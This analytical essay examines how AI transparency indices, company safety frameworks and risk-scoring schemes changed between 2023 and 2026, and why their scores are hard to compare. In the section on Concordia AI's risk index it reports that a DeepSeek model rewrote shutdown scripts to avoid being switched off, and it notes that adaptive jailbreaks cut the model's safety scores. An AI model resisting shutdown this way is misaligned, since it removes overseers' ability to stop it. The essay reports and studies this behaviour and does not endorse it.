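The 14.2-point increase is mostly a real gain in transparency. AI21 Labs and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, published the carbon emissions from training their models, which nobody outside the companies had known. But a new reporting channel can produce such a jump only once, because companies could release all the information they already had at the same time. The next edition would not show a second jump even if they stayed just as open.

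Some points were also easy to earn. Scores on data labour, the human work of creating and labelling training data, rose from 17 to 50 percent, partly because three developers stated that they used no outside workers for it. The other 11 scored 36 percent. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had taken down an inaccurate tool for detecting machine-generated content. This implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4, and its score rose by one point.

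The 2024 average covers only the 14 companies that agreed to write reports, out of 19 the team approached. Cohere and Inflection, both in the 2023 edition, declined. Inflection had been one of the three lowest scorers. Leaving out companies that decline to report probably raises the average.

### The fall of 2025 in the same nine companies

The 2025 edition scored 13 companies. Four were new, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's own web page, gives their scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Five developers from 2024 had left. The other nine appear in both editions:

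| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
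| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Average of these nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |
| Average of all companies in the edition | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 | |

(The 2025 paper at one point gives Meta's fall since 2024 as 23 points, but that is its fall since 2023.)

The matched sample fell by about six points, roughly a third of the headline figure. The remaining 11 points come from the change of companies. The five developers that left had averaged 62.6 in 2024 and had raised that year's average by 2.6 points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 and lowered the 2025 average by 8.5:

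$$17.2 \approx 6.1 + 2.6 + 8.5$$

An average of nine companies is sensitive to each of them. Without IBM it falls by 10.8 points, and without Mistral by only 2.3. The median change is −6, and seven of the nine scored lower, so "most companies scored somewhat lower" is a fair description of the table. The size of the fall depends on which companies the reader cares about:

| Companies | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
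|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 49.6 | 38.4 | −11.2 |

The five companies in the last row belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, and all five scored lower. For a reader who worries mainly about the most powerful models, this row is probably more relevant than the nine-company average, which includes 47 points of gains from IBM and Writer. These five and AI21 Labs are the only companies in all three editions. The six averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025, which is still about seven points above their 2023 average.

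### Who wrote the reports

According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 to 30 percent in 2025. Seven companies wrote reports, and the team prepared reports on six others that it considered too important to leave out. The company-written reports averaged 54.1 points, and the team-written reports averaged 25.

If the team had followed the 2024 rule and scored only companies that volunteered, it would have reported an average of 54, a fall of about four points instead of 17. That average would have been easier to compare with 2024's, but it would have described the industry in 2025 less accurately because it left out Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

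Some of the gap between the two kinds of report arises because a company can reveal something new in its own report, while researchers can only find what is already public. On 59 percent of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. But companies that don't write reports may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators on which a company can score only if it has publicly released something, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

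The difference looks small partly because all 13 companies met two of the six indicators, a log of changes and terms of use. On the other four, companies that wrote reports averaged 2.6 and those that declined averaged 1.5. The companies that declined do seem to disclose less, but there are too few indicators to tell how much less.

Mistral's score fell 37 points from 2024 to 2025, for several possible reasons. In 2024 the company wrote its own report and chose to have Mistral 7B scored, a model whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 it sent no report, and the team scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are closed. Mistral lost 15 points on the upstream indicators and met none of them in 2025. It may well have become more secretive about its leading models, but the fall also reflects the change of model and of the report's author.

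Companies can also raise their scores through their choice of which model is scored. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a company could nominate its most transparent model instead of its most important one, and that they could not check for this. IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, according to its report, and got the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues observed that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power are the most opaque.

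### Nine indicators in common

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, the team kept nine unchanged, derived 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 from scratch. The 6.1-point fall in the matched sample therefore comes from comparing the same companies' scores on two largely different tests.

Capabilities are the clearest case of a score that fell because the questions changed. In 2024 developers earned 89 percent of the points for disclosing what their models can do. In 2025 they earned 40 percent, or 44 percent counting only the nine companies in both editions. Yet 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities. Under the old criteria, a developer earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Under the new criteria, developers must say which capabilities they specifically optimised for in the later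 stages of training, and only seven companies did. They must also disclose how far the training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate the model. No company disclosed this adequately, so none could score more than 75 percent on the topic.

Other changes made points easier to get. Companies once had to report on all their data sources, but now they need to name only the five largest. A company that trains its model on a supplier's computers can earn a point for energy use by explaining that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. For the first time, the team also gave companies an example of a good answer to each question, and IBM nearly always followed the examples' format. The new list is therefore not harder throughout, and it may not have lowered every company's score by a similar amount.

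The cleanest comparison would use only the nine companies and the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues describe how those companies' answers on those indicators changed, but they give no score and do not name the indicators. The team has published the companies' reports, so it could easily add up the scores. The result would still be coarse, because each indicator would account for 11 percentage points.

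The questions on computing power allow a rougher check, since the team describes them as largely unchanged. Developers earned 51 percent of these points in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025. The nine companies in both editions earned 30 percent in 2025. Without the group behind the coding model StarCoder, which earned every upstream point in 2024 and was not in the 2025 edition, the 2024 figure would still be about 47 percent. New questions on water use and on how a company divides its computers between teams may explain some of the drop, but they are only two of the nine questions, so companies probably did become less open about computing power.

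### Information that companies stopped publishing

The best evidence of a decline is in the reports themselves. Wan and colleagues found companies that had answered a question in 2024 and no longer answered it, or answered it less fully, in 2025:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training | A reference to its suppliers' sustainability programmes |
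| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power | Nothing |
| OpenAI | How staff and software detect misuse, and what penalties follow | A brief remark that the model can refuse to generate images |
| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips used in training | The type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | Kinds of harmful content that Llama 2 should avoid | No similar list for Llama 4 |
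| Amazon | Notice to customers of new versions, and time to move to them | A label for each model's stage of life |

These cases don't depend on the total score or on which other companies the team included. All four companies wrote their own reports in both years, so the switch to team-written reports cannot explain the cases either. Most of the cases concern a new model. The facts about the older models are still public, but the companies did not publish the same facts about the new ones. Meta, for example, released no technical report for Llama 4.

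At least some of this was deliberate. Google acknowledges in its report that it does not publish the information behind 30 of the 100 indicators. It says exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic calls the information for 27 indicators proprietary. In 2024, some companies also cited trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits over training data.

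The withdrawals show that particular companies became less open about particular things, but not that companies as a group withdrew more than they added, because the researchers picked the cases as examples and published no count of losses and gains. Companies also disclosed new information. IBM and Writer revealed what their models had cost to build, and eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study had found that most companies with a public commitment had published nothing about protecting models from theft by the end of 2024.

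The researchers list Mistral's move from open to closed weights as a regression, but it is not really a withdrawal of information, since Mistral is clear that the new model is closed. In the same paper, they distinguish transparency, which is public access to information, from openness, which is public access to the model's weights. By these definitions, the point for open weights measures openness rather than transparency.

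### Relevance at the cost of comparison

The founding paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to show whether the industry was becoming more or less transparent. It also said that future versions would adjust the indicators as the technology and the policy debate changed. In 2024 the team kept the 2023 indicators so that readers could compare the first two editions, but warned that they might raise the standards because most developers already met many of the indicators.

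There were good reasons for the 2025 overhaul. Companies had been earning points for useless statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". Scorers had usually rounded up when a disclosure deserved half a point. There was no clear standard for whether outsiders could repeat a company's tests, so the new list requires companies to disclose the code and prompts. The old list had no questions on newer subjects, such as training data generated by other AI models or the standards that let AI agents work together. The team also wanted to learn more about the companies themselves, so it added questions on internal organisation, oversight and protection for whistleblowers.

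Scores would be easier to compare across years if the index still used the 2023 list, but companies could earn points for vague descriptions, and the index would omit much of what governments and customers now want to know. For anyone who uses the index to decide what a company ought to disclose, or to choose between suppliers this year, the overhaul was probably worth making scores harder to compare over time.

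The team could have kept the scores more comparable, however, without asking every question from both lists. That would have nearly doubled the work for companies, and one company declined to write even the normal report because its team was too busy. The index team could have kept 25 or 30 indicators unchanged instead of nine, and published a separate score for them. It could also have rescored the 2024 reports on the 36 derived indicators, to show how much the new definitions alone changed the scores. This wouldn't work for the 55 new indicators, because nobody had asked companies about them in 2024.

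Bommasani and colleagues called the first two editions v1.0 and v1.1, so readers could tell that they belonged together. The team could easily have called the 2025 edition v2.0 to mark the start of a new series. Instead, it identifies all three editions by year and reports their averages as a single series. Wan and colleagues caution that different indicators, companies and reporting methods may all have contributed to the fall in the average score. The web page mentions near the top that the team added indicators and raised the standard for several, but the first main finding it lists is that companies scored worse, with a 17-point decrease.

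### The next edition

A search in early December 2026 found no 2026 edition. The first two editions came out seven months apart and the third 19 months later, so a fourth may still be coming. If it keeps the 2025 list of indicators, readers will be able to compare consecutive editions on the same indicators for the first time since 2024.

The team expects scores to rise because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. The team wrote the 2025 data indicators to match the official template for that summary. But the law requires developers to publish little else. If scores rise on training data and stay low on computing power and usage, the law is the most likely explanation, rather than a general return to openness.

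## Risk levels in AI companies' own frameworks, and SaferAI's scores of those frameworks

AI companies also assign risk levels to their own models under their own safety frameworks. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model called Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and since May 2025 Anthropic has run its more capable models behind protections it calls ASL-3. A transparency score only describes a company, but a risk level should lead the company to act, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release. The level's meaning can therefore change if the company redefines it, or if the company keeps the definition but changes the actions it requires.

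### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December of that year. The framework's scorecard had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, once before safeguards and once after them. The worst category set the overall level. OpenAI promised to release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards, and to keep developing only models that rated high or lower.

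When a model's overall risk level is that of its worst category, dropping a category can lower the overall level but never raise it. In 2023, a model that rated high for persuasion and medium for everything else would have been high overall, so OpenAI could not have released it. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three categories (biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement), and the same model would not rate high in any of them.

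OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not meet the new criteria. According to The Decoder, a risk must meet all five, including that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that persuasion may need a response from society as a whole, but that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Under the first version, persuasion risk was critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version has no risk level for that ability.

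The second version also has only two levels. A high capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a critical one could open new pathways. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. That makes the change sound bigger than it was. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if safeguards brought its rating down to medium.

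The bigger change is that since 2025 "high" has referred to what a model can do, and OpenAI no longer rates the risk that remains after safeguards. Instead, an internal advisory group judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. A "high" from 2024 therefore can't be compared with one from 2026, and readers have lost the rating that showed how much OpenAI thought its safeguards achieved. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, calls the new "high" threshold for cybersecurity vague and points out that it requires automation. A model that made human hackers far more effective without replacing them might stay below it.

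### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's definition of Critical for cybersecurity has barely changed since 2023. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimated that the monitoring required about 20 percent more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first at this level,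 and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

The rating thus led to expensive action within days, which no reading of the Doomsday Clock or IMD's clock has done. But a Critical rating now requires different action than it did in 2023. Under the first version, OpenAI would have had to stop developing Astra unless safeguards reduced the risk to High, and it could have released the model only if they reduced it to Medium. Under the second version, it can release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Both rules might lead to the same decision about Astra, but the first would have required OpenAI to state the level of the remaining risk, which outsiders could then dispute.

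Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but a search found no published new version as of early December 2026. If the new version changes the definition of Critical, OpenAI will need to say whether Astra is still Critical under the new definition. Otherwise nobody will be able to compare Astra's risk level with those of its successors.

### ASL-3 in 2023 and in 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and organised it around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily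 pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards.

The table compares ASL-3 in that version with its counterpart in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What ASL-3 refers to | A class of models and the safeguards they need | Safeguards that Anthropic already uses |
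| What calls for it | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that a model can copy itself and survive on its own | A model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons |
| How Anthropic decides | Tests chosen in advance, run at least every three months, with a sixfold safety margin | An overall assessment of the evidence, in a risk report every three to six months |
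| What Anthropic promises | To have the safeguards ready before it goes further | To keep protections at least as strong, though details may change |
| If safeguards fall behind | A temporary pause in training | No automatic pause, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" one |

Most of these changes came one at a time. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using ASLs to classify models. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself, at the level Anthropic had first set, did not require ASL-3 after all. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by an employee. That may be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made the change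 for this reason or because it could not meet its own standard in time.

Anthropic's commitments weakened most clearly above ASL-3. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and said that this threshold would require more than ASL-3. Version 3.4 has a similar threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic itself plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It now lists the tougher security standard among its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, so the rewrite left customers as well protected as before but changed the promise about more dangerous models.

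### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, dropped the promise to pause. The company justified the rewrite partly on the grounds that it had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

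Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND has called its top standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would undermine the point of the policy. That was the better choice for anyone who follows the levels over time, because readers could see that Anthropic had dropped a promise, whereas a diluted ASL-4 would have made it look as if the promise had been kept.

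Third, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics reply that Anthropic could have made its 2023 policy conditional on what competitors did, but did not. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless.

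The critics have the stronger case on the meaning of the level. Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that it would have competitors, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. The new policy may still be wiser than the old one, but anyone who used the old ASL system to predict what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model would have been wrong.

### A threshold that kept moving

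Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, AI would reach it by compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could take this to mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI itself improves, and that it meant the second. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, which makes training nine times as effective. Doubling the rate of progress then means fitting two such years into one:

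$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

This is a harder test, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic settled another ambiguity in version 3.4. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady pace is weaker evidence of that. The reasoning makes sense, but both clarifications ruled out readings under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner.

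Four assessments appeared within a week in November 2026. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July. A day later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed it. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

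Crossing the threshold has limited automatic consequences. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk report if it redacts the public version heavily. It must delay development only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's own steps as "voluntary actions", so the pause seems to have been a new decision by its leaders. Without a rule requiring the pause, outsiders could not have predicted it from the threshold, and they cannot tell from the policy when it will end.

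### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. Each marks an ability that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compared versions 2.0 and 3.0, both from 2025, and found that many definitions had become less precise:

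| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One general threshold |
| AI research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Updates to the safety argument | The company will make them | The company may make them if it considers them necessary |
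| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

The new wording for AI research no longer ties the threshold to a fixed baseline. If AI progressed at a rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and 1.6 in the next two years, a rate of 2.4 would be well over twice the 2020–2024 rate but only 1.5 times the more recent one. If "historical rates" includes years in which AI was already speeding up research, the threshold rises with the acceleration it is meant to detect. Anthropic's definition avoids this because its baseline excludes periods in which AI contributed significantly.

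Version 3.0 also allows Google DeepMind to justify a release by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar provisions, although Anthropic requires its board to approve any risk report in which this argument plays a major role. A standard that depends on competitors' models can weaken without anyone redefining it. If each company releases a model slightly riskier than the last one on the market, each release adds little risk, but the total keeps growing.

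### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Because companies rewrite their own levels, outsiders need another measure to tell whether a framework has become weaker. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study, provided one by scoring the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could earn 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, and it earned more for writing "we will" than "we may consider". The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria in its own company grades.

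The criteria have different weights within four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. With $w_i$ for the final weight of criterion $i$ and $s_{ci}$ for company $c$'s score on it,

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_i w_i\, s_{ci} \qquad\qquad \text{peer ceiling} = \sum_i w_i \max_c s_{ci}$$

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on every criterion.

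| Score in percent | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all 12 | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34 | 33 | 24 | 21 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 18 | 51 |
| Risk identification | 26 | 32 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 22 | 7 | 16 | 47 |
| Risk analysis | 21 | 28 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 21 | 5 | 17 | 28 |
| Risk treatment | 41 | 38 | 24 | 20 | 27 | 5 | 12 | 21 | 54 |
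| Governance | 49 | 35 | 38 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 7 | 20 | 75 |

SaferAI scores companies against a standard that none of them meets, so a low score does not mean that a company is doing only a third or a fifth of what is possible. The peer ceiling, which combines the companies' best commitments, helps show what they could already do. In governance, companies have between them made most of the commitments SaferAI wants, and each could copy what the others have done. In risk analysis, the best commitments together reach only 28 percent. No company defines how much risk it will accept in terms that outsiders could check, and the necessary methods may not exist yet.

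The ceiling is less useful for tracking the industry over time because it depends on which companies SaferAI includes, and it falls if the company with the best commitment on some criterion withdraws that commitment. The other companies would then be closer to the ceiling without having improved. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five developers has the top score. Some of those companies may find it easy to make commitments they will never have to carry out.

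Anthropic's first place also depends on the weights. If governance were left out, OpenAI would average 33 percent and Anthropic 29. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Getting help from the scorer is an easy way to do well on its criteria, though it doesn't make the framework bad.

SaferAI says that it scores companies' documents, not their practice, so a company can get credit for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A company with careful staff and a vague framework would score lower than its practice deserves. SaferAI also scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company can do well by defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. These choices help explain why SaferAI puts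 Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also looked at what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

### How revisions moved the scores

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on the study, so its researchers could score the changes. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying the police immediately in an emergency. By August the first commitment was gone, and the second had become "we may notify". SaferAI lowered xAI's scores for outside testing and for handling incidents. xAI had also removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Grok 4, which came out in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity.

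Those substantial changes hardly show in the totals. SaferAI published an earlier set of scores in July 2025, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes as using 65 criteria on the same percentage scale.

| Company | July 2025 | Later study | Revised its framework in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | No |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | No |
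| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | Yes |

Anthropic and Meta each lost a point, although SaferAI reports no revision by either company. The most likely reason is that its researchers rechecked all the scores for consistency. A one-point change is therefore too small to show that a framework changed, and xAI's two-point fall is barely large enough. Google DeepMind's total stayed the same, even though SaferAI lists five changes that lowered its scores on particular criteria. Improvements on other criteria may have offset these changes, or the changes may have carried too little weight to alter the total. The study also contains two sets of governance figures for five companies, which differ by up to four points. G42, for instance, has 38 percent in the results and 42 percent in the discussion. The scores for single criteria, and the quotations SaferAI publishes with them,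 are better evidence of whether a framework became weaker.

SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, are hard to compare with later ones because they counted everything a company had made public, including research papers, while the later ones count only the framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in the first ratings, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. SaferAI had good reasons for the change in method, since a framework is a formal commitment and the old rule favoured companies that publish a lot. But Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of research, so it could have lost points under the new rule without weakening any commitment. Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their method fixed over time, but that can only apply to the scores since 2025.

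Keeping the criteria fixed will not be enough for the next comparison either. The study covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025, and a search found no published SaferAI scores for version 3.0 of the policy or later versions. On the same criteria, Anthropic would presumably lose points for dropping the promise to pause and might gain some for its new rules on outside review. But it has moved many of its concrete plans into a separate roadmap and its risk assessments into separate reports. SaferAI's rule is to score only the framework, which would leave out much of this material. If it includes the new documents, part of any rise in the score will come from the additional documents.

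### What a change log should contain

Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a revision reflects something the company learned or a weaker commitment. They contrast the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind with Anthropic's long public explanation of version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic also lists every version since 2023 and marks the edits in most of them. Even so, a company can play down a change in its own summary. On its website, Anthropic called the April 2026 edits minor and wrote that they did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's change log it mentioned "some substantive changes" to the threshold for AI research.

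The law may also push companies towards vaguer wording. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A firm promise earns points from SaferAI but exposes the company to fines if it breaks that promise. Saying only that it "may" do something avoids this risk. A log of changes would at least show when a company had replaced a firm promise with "may".

A more useful log would also apply the old rules to the newest models, which amounts to back-scoring for risk levels. For example, on 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI that can do the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 replaced the policy two weeks later, and the version in force in late 2026 has no threshold for entry-level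 work. The change may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, similar to what crossing the threshold would have required. But if Anthropic had kept reporting against the old threshold for another model or two, outsiders would know whether and when its models crossed it in 2026.

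## Concordia AI's risk index for frontier models

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety and governance organisation, scores AI models, whereas SaferAI scores what companies write about risk. A company can score well with SaferAI and still release a dangerous model. In 2025 Concordia launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which uses benchmarks to compare models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain a model gets a Capability Score for what it could do and a Safety Score for how well it behaves, and Concordia combines the two into a Risk Index.

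Scores for models should be easier to compare over time than grades for companies, because testers can often run a new benchmark on an old model but can't give a new questionnaire to a company as it was in 2024.

### Capability and safety in one number

A Risk Index should be high when a model could do serious harm and little stops it from doing so. The simplest rule that behaves this way multiplies the Capability Score $C$ by the part of the Safety Score $S$ that is missing:

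$$R = C \times \left(1 - \frac{S}{100}\right)$$

This rule is only an illustration, and Concordia's own formula may treat the two scores differently. The table applies it to two invented models.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and well guarded | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| Weaker and unguarded | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| The capable model under a determined attack | 80 | 40 | 48 |

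The weaker model gets the higher score as long as the capable model's safeguards hold. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a separate report that DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise or veto, jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model lowered its safety performance by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In the third row, a loss of 50 points makes the capable model much riskier than the weaker one. Which model ranks as riskier therefore depends on how hard the testers try to break the safeguards.

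A model's score also depends on whether it is tested with guardrails. DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Under the multiplication rule, a score based on this behaviour alone would be more than three times as high for the unguarded version. Both figures are useful, because the lower one applies to customers of a guarded service and the higher one to people who download the weights. But a series that switched from one to the other would show a large change in risk even if the model stayed the same.

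Multiplication makes the index very sensitive to changes in the safety score when safety is already high. Five more points of safety halve the capable model's risk from 8 to 4, but reduce the weaker model's only from 28 to 26. Averaging capability and missing safety would avoid this, but would give a risk of about 50 to a model that refuses nothing but can't do anything.

### Records that can only rise

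Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that models released in the previous year had set record Risk Indices in all four domains. The record rose 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biological risks, 17 percent in chemical risks and 50 percent in loss of control.

These figures describe a cumulative maximum, the highest score that any model has reached so far. If $R_i$ is the score of model $i$, and the model came out at time $t_i$, then

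$$M_t = \max_{t_i \le t} R_i$$

A new model can raise $M_t$ but cannot lower it. In the invented example below, the record rises by 30 percent over the year, although the models released at the end are safer than those released at the start.

| Quarter | Average of new models | Highest new model | Cumulative maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 33 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 24 | 35 | 52 |
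| 4 | 18 | 28 | 52 |

Risk trends differed between model families. The cyber, biological and chemical risk of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. The GPT and Claude families stayed low-risk in every domain. Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply, as did the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models. A reader who saw only the four records would conclude that the whole industry was getting more dangerous, even though some developers had improved and others had never been near the record.

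There is still a good argument for a cumulative maximum. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep their copies, so a safer successor does not remove the danger of the old model. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it or add a filter, so a record that includes closed models may come from one that no longer exists in that form. A record for open-weight models alone would have a clear meaning because it would refer to the most dangerous model that anyone can still download.

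The same kind of line suits capability better than risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses step lines to show the best model so far on each kind of task. A later, weaker model doesn't change what AI has already been shown to do. But risk also depends on safeguards, so it can fall as they improve.

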